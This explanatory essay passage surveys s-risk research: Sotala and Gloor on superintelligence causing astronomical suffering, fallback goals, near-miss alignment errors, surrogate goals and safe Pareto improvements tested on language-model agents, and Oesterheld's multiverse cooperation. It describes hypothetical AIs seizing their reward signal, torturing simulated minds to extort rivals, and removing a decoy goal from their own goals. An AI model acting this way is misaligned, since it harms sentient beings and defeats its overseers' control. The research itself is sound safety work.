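| 9 happy, 1 unhappy | 9 happy, 1 unhappy | +16 | Astronomical |
| 4 happy, 6 unhappy | 9 happy, 1 unhappy | +6 | Astronomical, net |
| 4 happy, 6 unhappy | 4 happy, 6 unhappy | −4 | Astronomical, net, pan-generational |

A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and suffering with equal weight, could accept the suffering in the first two futures because they also contain so many happy lives. The third future is worse than extinction, which scores 0, and Sotala and Gloor say a classical utilitarian would want to avoid that future under all circumstances.

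These verdicts depend on counting lives without weighing how intense their happiness or suffering is. If a life of agony is ten times as bad as a happy life is good, the first future scores 18 − 20 = −2, and the same utilitarian should prefer an empty universe. So even people who give suffering no special priority might find a merely "astronomical" outcome worse than extinction.

### A superintelligence as the cure

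Sotala and Gloor don't expect technology to remove suffering by itself. They cite factory farming and the transatlantic slave trade, which better ships made possible, as cases where technology contributed to suffering. Competition can also force people into outcomes they all dislike. Bostrom had imagined a future economy of brain uploads, software copies of human minds, in which anxious or unhappy workers are the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this is true only if economic pressure favors well-being.

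Technology could also give cruel people more power. A society that enjoyed punishment could keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or fill its online war games with characters that feel pain.

A superintelligence with good values could prevent all this if it became a singleton, a single agent in control of the world. It could forbid a painful but profitable way of working, and nobody could gain an advantage by ignoring the ban. Sotala and Gloor think other kinds of singleton, such as a world government, are unlikely to arise soon. But an AI powerful enough to enforce such a ban everywhere could also impose the wrong values everywhere.

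### A superintelligence as the cause

The paper describes three ways in which a superintelligence might cause astronomical suffering. The first is through suffering subroutines. An AI with large projects would need many worker programs, and pain might be the simplest way to make them avoid damage, since evolution arrived at it. The workers might feel little happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers escape, while joy encourages people to play and build skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers might therefore make them capable of fear but have no reason to give them joy.

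An AI could build such workers because its designers taught it to care only about humanlike minds, or because they failed to make it care about suffering at all. Even an AI whose goal is to maximize happiness could build them. Bostrom had estimated that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones.

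"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of minds inside simulations. To study psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate where aliens might be. An AI that cares only about humans, or about nobody, could do either without hesitation. It could also torture simulated minds to extort something from a rival that cares about them. Its creators might also tell it to give every living person, including sadists, a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions.

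In a "flawed realization", the AI gets human values mostly right but makes a ruinous mistake. For example, it might learn from history and give too much weight to values that people have since abandoned. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared that it caused improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. An AI that absorbed enough attitudes like this might tolerate suffering or even celebrate it.

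An earlier report, *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), pointed out that an AI with a modest goal could be more dangerous than one with an insatiable goal. A "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI with a pointless aim, aims to turn everything into paperclips and so has few resources to spare for simulations. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe, could devote nearly everything it controls to research and defence, including simulations of possible enemies. Gloor thought that AIs trained by rewards might become like the protector if they seized control of their own reward signal.

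### Are s-risks as probable as extinction?

Sotala and Gloor write in the paper's abstract that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. In the body, they make the weaker claim that several s-risks have a reasonable probability. They give no probability for s-risks, extinction or any of their scenarios. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala said that it was impossible to give probability estimates. Asked whether anyone had formally compared the causes of the two kinds of risk, he said he knew of no such analysis for either.

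The scenarios make s-risks plausible, but they cannot support the claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks. Many of the scenarios also depend on the same assumption, that software can suffer, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Sotala and Gloor mention two arguments for optimism. One is West's point that people are lazy rather than evil. The other comes from Carl Shulman, who imagined civilizations using some of their energy to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible. If both take the same amount of energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could make it outweigh suffering overall.

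Suppose ordinary activity creates one unit of suffering per unit of energy, while matter designed for the purpose creates 1,000 units of pleasure or suffering. If a civilization spends 1% of its energy on designed pleasure, 0.5% on designed suffering and the rest on ordinary activity, it produces 10 units of pleasure and just under 6 of suffering per unit of energy. The balance is positive, but the civilization creates nearly six times as much suffering as it would through ordinary activity alone. Shulman's argument is therefore a reason to think net suffering less likely, but it gives little reassurance about astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor add that someone might create designed suffering for extortion.

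### Failing safely

The third test is whether people can reduce the risk. Sotala and Gloor first recommend ordinary alignment work, which tries to give AI goals that fit human values. Most people do not want astronomical suffering, so an AI that shares their values should try to prevent it. A later paper, *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, warns that an AI aligned with society's present values might make the moral blind spots in those values permanent.

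Gloor had suggested a more modest aim in 2016, based on an idea of Tomasik's. Because avoiding the worst futures may be easier than creating a utopia, he proposed "fail-safe" measures that would make an AI cause less suffering if its designers lost control of it.

One such measure is a backup goal, which the 2017 paper calls a fallback goal. If the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks, a simpler and less ambitious goal takes over. Gloor admitted that people with different values might not agree on the checks, and that the switch might not happen when it should. The mechanism also has to keep working just after something else in the system has gone badly wrong. Another proposal was to test early AI systems only with "dummy goals". These would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but fairly harmless if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

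Sotala and Gloor also took up Yudkowsky's (2017) advice, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, to stay far away from any AI design that could produce a fate worse than death. Suppose an AI contains a complete description of human values, V, and tries to maximize it. One small error could make it maximize −V, and it would then have an exact description of the world people would hate most. Yudkowsky preferred early AIs that carry out limited tasks and do not contain the whole of V. Their trainers could give death and everything worse than death the same label, so a reversed goal would not single out the worst fates.

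Yudkowsky concluded that early AIs should not try to learn human values in general. This advice conflicts with some of the alignment work that Sotala and Gloor recommend, because many alignment researchers were trying to make AIs learn those values.

### When almost right is worse than wrong

Tomasik examines the same danger in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximizer has no special reason to create minds. As researchers move an AI's goals closer to human ones, the AI becomes more likely to fill the universe with creatures like us, and a small mistake could make their lives terrible. Tomasik calls such a mistake a "near miss". In his most extreme example, an error reverses the AI's goal, as Yudkowsky had feared. In a milder one, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI creates minds with depression or schizophrenia because its definition of happiness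 is slightly wrong.

He compares this to an incident in Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide meant to warn a colleague that an email from hackers was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Near misses could even make it harmful to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Suppose the future will otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching the AI to oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but an AI with the reversed goal would produce the full amount. The teaching therefore does more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and does not endorse its conclusion. The threshold would also rise to one in 10,000 if the error led the AI to produce only 1% of the possible suffering.

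Near misses would be very rare with no alignment research and impossible with perfect research, so the risk must be greatest somewhere in between. More research increases the risk before that point and reduces it afterwards, so near misses don't show that alignment research is bad. Tomasik does not estimate which side of that point we are on. He would rather see work aimed specifically at avoiding near misses than a general push for more or less alignment research. He also thinks it is not obvious that near misses are worse overall than complete misalignment. A slightly misaligned AI might still avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate animals being eaten alive if that helped it make paperclips.

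### Deflecting threats

Sotala and Gloor also warn that if several superintelligences exist and one has the fallback goal of reducing suffering, the others could threaten to create suffering unless it obeys them.

FRI researchers were already working on a defence against threats, in which an agent adopts an extra goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill people can now threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses, a threatener who follows through makes a sphere instead of killing people. Oesterheld had proposed this defence in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which appeared on his own website in 2017 and on FRI's blog in February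 2018.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example of a surrogate goal. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her running the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

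Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, that the advertisements would cost him $500 and her $100, and that his agent gives in 70% of the time. If Alice threatens to advertise, Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 500 = $290, and her expected gain is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = $110. If she threatens to burn the money instead, her expected gain is still $110, but his expected loss falls to $140. The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that Alice carries out, but it doesn't stop extortion, since Bob still loses the market 70% of the time.

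The method fails if Alice doesn't believe that the agent cares about the burned money. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people usually judge an agent's values by its behaviour. Yet a good surrogate goal should hardly affect the agent's behaviour, because effort spent on it is wasted. He hopes that future AI systems will be transparent enough for others to check their goals directly.

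It also fails if Alice gains more from the original threat. Suppose she can secretly buy the advertisements for $60. Threatening to advertise is then worth 140 − 18 = $122 to her, so she prefers it to threatening to burn $100. Bob could tell his agent to react just as strongly if she burns only $50, which would make that threat worth $125. But this makes threatening Bob more profitable, even for people who pay full price for advertisements. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem mathematically.

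Yudkowsky had independently thought of a similar decoy, a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. An AI with a reversed goal would then fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper. But he thought the AI would delete the decoy from its goals, since no one would have a reason to produce the paper unless the AI dreaded it. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping the new goal, though he admitted it was unclear how to build in such a commitment.

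### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later developed a more general theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The paper studies people who send representatives to play a game for them. Before the game, the people can agree to give the representatives fewer options and different goals.

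*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players may be unable to agree on who should swerve, because each expects the other to back down.

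Instead, they agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and to accept new payoffs based on what they wrote. Each old payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The strategic situation has not changed, so the players have reason to write down what they would have done anyway, and nobody ends up worse off. The extra value comes partly from a third move, "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose it without a deal. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives them 3 in return, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. This works only if both players can bind themselves to the agreement.

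Oesterheld and colleagues also tried to give surrogate goals to AI agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether the agents responded to both the same way. One successful method used three prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any surrogate threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original. This worked about as well as extra training and far better than simple instructions, and it had the fewest side effects. The extra training used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The experiments measured how the threatened agent responds, but not whether a threatener would believe in the agent's surrogate goal.

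CLR made SPIs one of its two main research areas in 2026. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published that April, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal because no one could approve the change.

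An agent protected from the worst results of conflict might also demand more, as an insured driver might take more risks, which would give others a reason to refuse the deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would still choose an SPI. It assumes that agents can check how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, and that those who refuse an SPI do not bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni's agenda treats both assumptions as open problems and includes tests for whether current AI models make commitments that would rule out SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported some progress in its *Summer Update 2026* but said that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and it scheduled a four-week online course for August to train more people.

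## Oesterheld's argument for cooperation across the multiverse

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld made a case for cooperating with civilizations too distant for any message to reach. He argued that if we promote their values here, it becomes more likely that some of them are promoting ours. He had the idea after a conversation with Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. It extends Tomasik's case for compromise between value systems to parties who cannot negotiate, whereas surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are for agents who can threaten and bargain with one another.

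### Playing against a near-copy

Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma once against someone who thinks almost exactly as you do. Each of you can keep $2 or give the other $5, without seeing the other's choice. You get $5 each if you both give and $2 each if you both keep. But whatever the other player does, you end up $2 richer by keeping.

According to causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best effects. Your choice has no effect on the other player's, so under this theory you should keep the $2. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news. Suppose that, whichever option you choose, there is an 80% chance that your near-copy chooses the same one. If you give, you can expect 0.8 × $5 = $4. If you keep, you can expect $2 + 0.2 × $5 = $3. Giving is better news, so under evidential decision theory you should give.

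Oesterheld derives a general rule that cooperation in such cases is worthwhile if the gift is larger than its cost divided by the increase in the chance that the other player gives when you do. Here your giving raises that chance from 20% to 80%, a difference of 0.6, so the gift must exceed $2 / 0.6, or about $3.33. The weaker the link between the players, the larger the gift has to be.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality" in 1983. He ran a similar game with 20 friends and colleagues and hoped most would cooperate, but 14 defected. One of the six cooperators said he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide, and they can reward or punish each other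 later.

### From the near-copy to the multiverse

Four premises turn the game into an argument about distant civilizations.

- The universe contains many reasoners like us. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe large enough to do so, including a single infinite space. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also be enough.
- Some of these reasoners have different values. A decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, not which goals to have. Tomasik and Yudkowsky, for example, both accept that non-causal considerations are important, but they want very different things.
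- Our choices are evidence about theirs. If distant agents think about cooperation as we do, our decision to cooperate makes it more likely that they decide the same.
- We care what happens far away, and they care what happens here. Otherwise neither side could do anything for the other.

Cooperation must also benefit both sides. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or create a happy society full of art and science that is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. In another world, someone who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make things more interesting, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If they reason alike, each should give weight to the other's values, because doing so is evidence that the other does too. In the simplest version, where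 everyone makes the same choice, Oesterheld finds that an agent's own values deserve no priority.

A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose you can give up 1 unit by your own values to produce 10 units spread evenly over N other value systems. N similar agents, one for each of those systems, face the same choice, and your values are among those they can help. If your cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by d, your values can expect to gain

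N × d × (10 / N) = 10d.

An agent gives up 1 unit by cooperating, so it gains overall when d is greater than 0.1. The number of agents doesn't affect this threshold, because more helpers also means more value systems to help.

The premise about the size of the universe is probably the easiest to accept, and Oesterheld argues that it need not be certain. Even if there is only a 50% chance that many similar agents exist, our choices matter far more if they do, so we should give that possibility extra weight. (This doesn't work for someone who cares about average welfare, since one planet has little influence on the average of a huge universe.) An infinite universe is a harder problem because it may already contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering, which would make it unclear how any act could make the total better or worse. Oesterheld expects a solution that preserves most ordinary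 conclusions. The problem also affects other moral views that add up value across the whole universe, so it is not a reason to reject his argument in particular.

### Why nobody has to return the favor

In ordinary cooperation, people help those who can help them back. Oesterheld uses a line of players to show why superrational cooperation doesn't need this kind of exchange. Each player can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person in line, and nobody can repay the person behind them. If you don't know your place in the line, your decision to give is evidence that the player behind you gave too. You can then expect about $5, more than the $2 you could have kept.

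A civilization might likewise help others that could never do anything for it, while receiving help from civilizations it cannot benefit or even identify. It has no reason to fake generosity, since no one can observe it, and deciding to fake it would be evidence that others are faking too. Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude only agents who reject this kind of reasoning, because no cooperator loses anything by that rule. Excluding anyone else would be evidence that other cooperators are looking for excuses to exclude us.

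Cooperation fails when the players know their positions in the line. The player at the back has nobody behind her, so she keeps her $2. The next player foresees this and keeps his, and the same reasoning leads everyone else to keep theirs. Oesterheld's remedy is an "updateless" decision theory, under which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their position. That would restrain a civilization that discovers it is the most powerful one, but only if it had already accepted such a theory. A civilization that learns of its strength first may see no reason to accept it.

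### Does the evidence give us a reason to act?

Many philosophers would reject the argument at the step involving the near-copy. Oesterheld cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor rewards people it expects to pass up a small, certain gain. About 30% of philosophers took the gain, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% passed it up. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take it.

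A common objection to evidential reasoning is that it advises against acts that are bad news but not harmful. Suppose a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Chewing gum is then a sign of having the gene, but refusing it would be foolish, since that leaves the gene in place and removes the protection. Oesterheld replies that the correlation between similar reasoners is different, because it arises from working through the same problem in the same way. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy. He adds that even evidential decision theory may recommend the gum, since people who chew out of habit are poor evidence about someone who has read a study of the link and thought it over.

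These replies show that a person can cooperate with a near-copy without accepting silly medical advice. They don't prove that cooperating is rational, and no experiment could. If you and your copy both give and each receive $5, a defender of causal decision theory will say that your copy would have given anyway and that you wasted $2.

Causal decision theory allows a little of the cooperation Oesterheld argues for. Someone who expects to be copied tomorrow can commit today to cooperating, and the commitment will cause the copies to cooperate. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, something like this copying happens all the time. But no commitment made today can affect aliens who already exist independently of us.

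A causal decision theorist who is uncertain about their theory might still have a reason to take part. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, mentions that any nonzero credence in evidential decision theory may be enough, because so much more is at stake if it is true. A convinced causal theorist could reasonably refuse this bet, because accepting it would mean basing their life choices on a theory they consider almost certainly false.

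### How alike do we have to be?

Oesterheld doesn't expect most distant agents to resemble him closely, so his argument relies on how many there are. Suppose that 99.99% of them make decisions that don't correlate with ours, but that a billion do, and that each of these is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Then, if we cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

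In the example above, a d of 0.01 gains your own values only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 units in return for the 1 unit you give up, and adding more agents with new values does not help. A larger number of agents helps only if many of them share each set of values. If a million agents hold each set, your values gain 10 million × d, and the one unit you give up hardly matters. However, your cooperation is also evidence that the other agents who share your values will cooperate, and each of them gives up a unit that would have served those values. If it raises their probability of cooperating by e, your values lose about a million × e. Your values therefore gain from cooperation when 10d is greater than e. Very weak correlations can be enough, as long as the correlation with agents who have different values is more than a tenth as strong as the correlation with agents who share yours.

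Treutlein reaches the same kind of condition in a general model. An agent compares the help that other types of agent would give with what its own type would give up, weighting both by how common it believes each type to be. Treutlein argues that these beliefs can also include doubts about whether others are similar enough.

In one of Treutlein's examples, agents of two types can spend resources on either type's goals. The benefit grows with the square root of the amount spent, so the first units do the most good. If each type believes that half of all agents belong to the other type, cooperation raises each type's expected benefit by about 41%. The gain is only about 5% if each believes the other type makes up a quarter of all agents, and about 0.6% if it makes up a tenth. The gain shrinks so quickly because there are fewer partners and each spends less on the other type's goals. It shrinks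 more slowly if returns diminish faster than in the square-root case.

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a shorter explanation of the idea, Gloor calls it "far from a trivial assumption" that our decisions predict those of agents with different goals. He thinks it may be extremely rare for two people on Earth to reason similarly enough, since sympathy for superrationality is only a small part of how someone thinks. But a vast universe would contain agents who match us in many other ways too, and he argues that it eventually becomes contradictory to suppose that they and we would reach opposite conclusions by the same reasoning about the same problem. This is convincing for agents who differ from us only in what they want, but it is less clear how many such agents there are, or whether their different values would change how they think about cooperation.

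Treutlein raises a further difficulty. To work out what I can infer about your choice from mine, I have to predict how you reason while you try to predict how I do. My beliefs about you may therefore depend on what I have already decided, so I can't settle the probabilities first and then choose the best act. Commenting on a draft, Max Daniel connected this problem to his doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for humans. He also thought earlier writing had given the problem too little emphasis.

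### Dividing the gains between unequal partners

The meaning of cooperation is obvious when everyone faces the same choice, but distant agents have different resources and opportunities, so they need some way to decide how much each should do for the others. Oesterheld proposes that they all pursue the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of their utility functions. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number showing how good it is for that agent.

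Oesterheld argues that the weights should be impartial. If everyone favors their own values slightly, they will all miss chances to give others a little more than they give up. But utility has no natural unit, so equal weights mean nothing until someone picks a scale. One common method scores each agent's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1. Under it, a millionaire might have to spend half her fortune on a beggar's goals and get little in return, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from cooperating, though he leaves open exactly how to measure that gain.

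The result is a bargain and can look quite unlike morality. Oesterheld acknowledges that a billionaire's interests would count for orders of magnitude more than a beggar's, and that most people would find this unethical as a moral rule. Animals and young children do not reason superrationally, so they get no weight of their own. Their suffering counts only to the extent that cooperators care about it, though many cooperators may.

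Treutlein proves that all cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities if they want an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. He doesn't want to derive the weights by putting everyone's utility on a common scale, because some agents might then do worse than they would without cooperating. Instead, he models the problem as bargaining, even though the agents never bargain with each other.

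In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's goals benefit equally from every unit. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so spending x units on them in one world is worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If they each spend 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 and he gets 2 + 2 = 4. Both are better off because the first few units spent on Bob's goals in Alice's world do a lot of good.

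Both also gain if each spends any other amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob's goals. Alice prefers a low amount and Bob a high one, and they cannot discuss it. Treutlein suggests that they might both settle on Nash's bargaining rule, which Tomasik had applied to ecologists and animal welfarists, because it stands out as a reasonable choice. Under this rule, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8.

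With more players, some may do better by leaving the general deal and cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that this can happen under Nash's rule. Two players who cooperate can even leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If players outside a group go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no deal that every possible group wants to stay in. The holders of a weak or unusual value system therefore can't assume that the others will include them.

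### What do distant agents want?

Oesterheld suggests two ways to learn about the values of agents we cannot observe. Researchers can study what people on Earth value, especially those who find superrationality convincing, and the biological and cultural evolution that produces values. He is interested in what people want for distant places, since an alien is unlikely to care how we treat our own friends. He cites research on people's hopes for future societies, in which participants most reliably supported policies they expected to make people more caring and moral, but he considers these results tentative.

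One objection is that all this is guesswork, so we should serve our own values. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth disagree a great deal, and nobody has a special reason to think that their side is typical elsewhere. In his summary for CLR, Gloor proposes starting with the value systems we know. He compares our world to a randomly chosen television channel, which is probably similar to at least some of the others.

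This is a fair reason to give other human values some weight, but humans could be a poor sample. Oesterheld says that most superrational agents might be artificial intelligences or software copies of brains. Mistakes also mean that cooperation needs stronger evidence to justify it. If only one in five attempts to help distant values succeeds, the 10 units in the earlier example fall to 2, and d has to be greater than 0.5 instead of 0.1.

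### What the paper recommends

Oesterheld favors work that is useful to many value systems. He would put more effort into widely shared concerns such as welfare, justice and freedom, and less into loyalty to a particular nation. He also recommends encouraging moral reflection, helping rival groups on Earth cooperate, and spreading the idea of superrational cooperation.

Oesterheld advises against campaigning for one set of values, as some suffering reducers do, except perhaps in a society whose values are far from the average among cooperators. If suffering reducers persuade a society with an average concern for suffering to care more about suffering and less about nature or happiness, this is evidence that people with the opposite priorities are doing the reverse elsewhere in the multiverse, so the efforts may cancel out.

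Perhaps Oesterheld's most important recommendation is to make sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Such an AI could work out the right compromise and correct mistakes in the human version. It could also stop using resources to benefit distant agents if it found that none existed. Programmers would still have to give it good values, because those values help determine the compromise. With m equally powerful civilizations, each civilization's values have a 1/m weight in the goals of all m AIs, so its total influence is as large as it would be without the compromise.

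Oesterheld also considered the fail-safe measures that Gloor had proposed in 2016. Many value systems agree on which futures to avoid, so this work is cooperative, but Oesterheld thought it was unlikely to be a top priority. Treutlein warned that promoting this kind of cooperation could backfire by making other risks from advanced AI worse.

People can have reasons to follow much of this advice, such as supporting moral reflection and peaceful compromise, even if they don't believe in a multiverse. Gloor thinks that in practice Oesterheld's argument mostly implies being as cooperative as possible towards other value systems. The case against campaigning for one's own values depends much more on the argument, as does the case for spending Earth's resources on goals that nobody here shares.

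### From MSR to ECL

Oesterheld called his idea "multiverse-wide superrationality", or MSR. Later writers call it "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL), and the EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* credits his 2017 paper with introducing it. Treutlein wrote a first version of the formal model in 2018 and revised it heavily for 2023.

Other work from 2023 dealt with AI, including Lukas Finnveden's *ECL with AI*. Researchers asked whether people can benefit the values of distant AIs, and whether human choices are similar enough to an AI's choices to be evidence about them. They also studied cooperation between parties in unequal positions. CLR's *Overview* lists research up to 2025 but states that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities".
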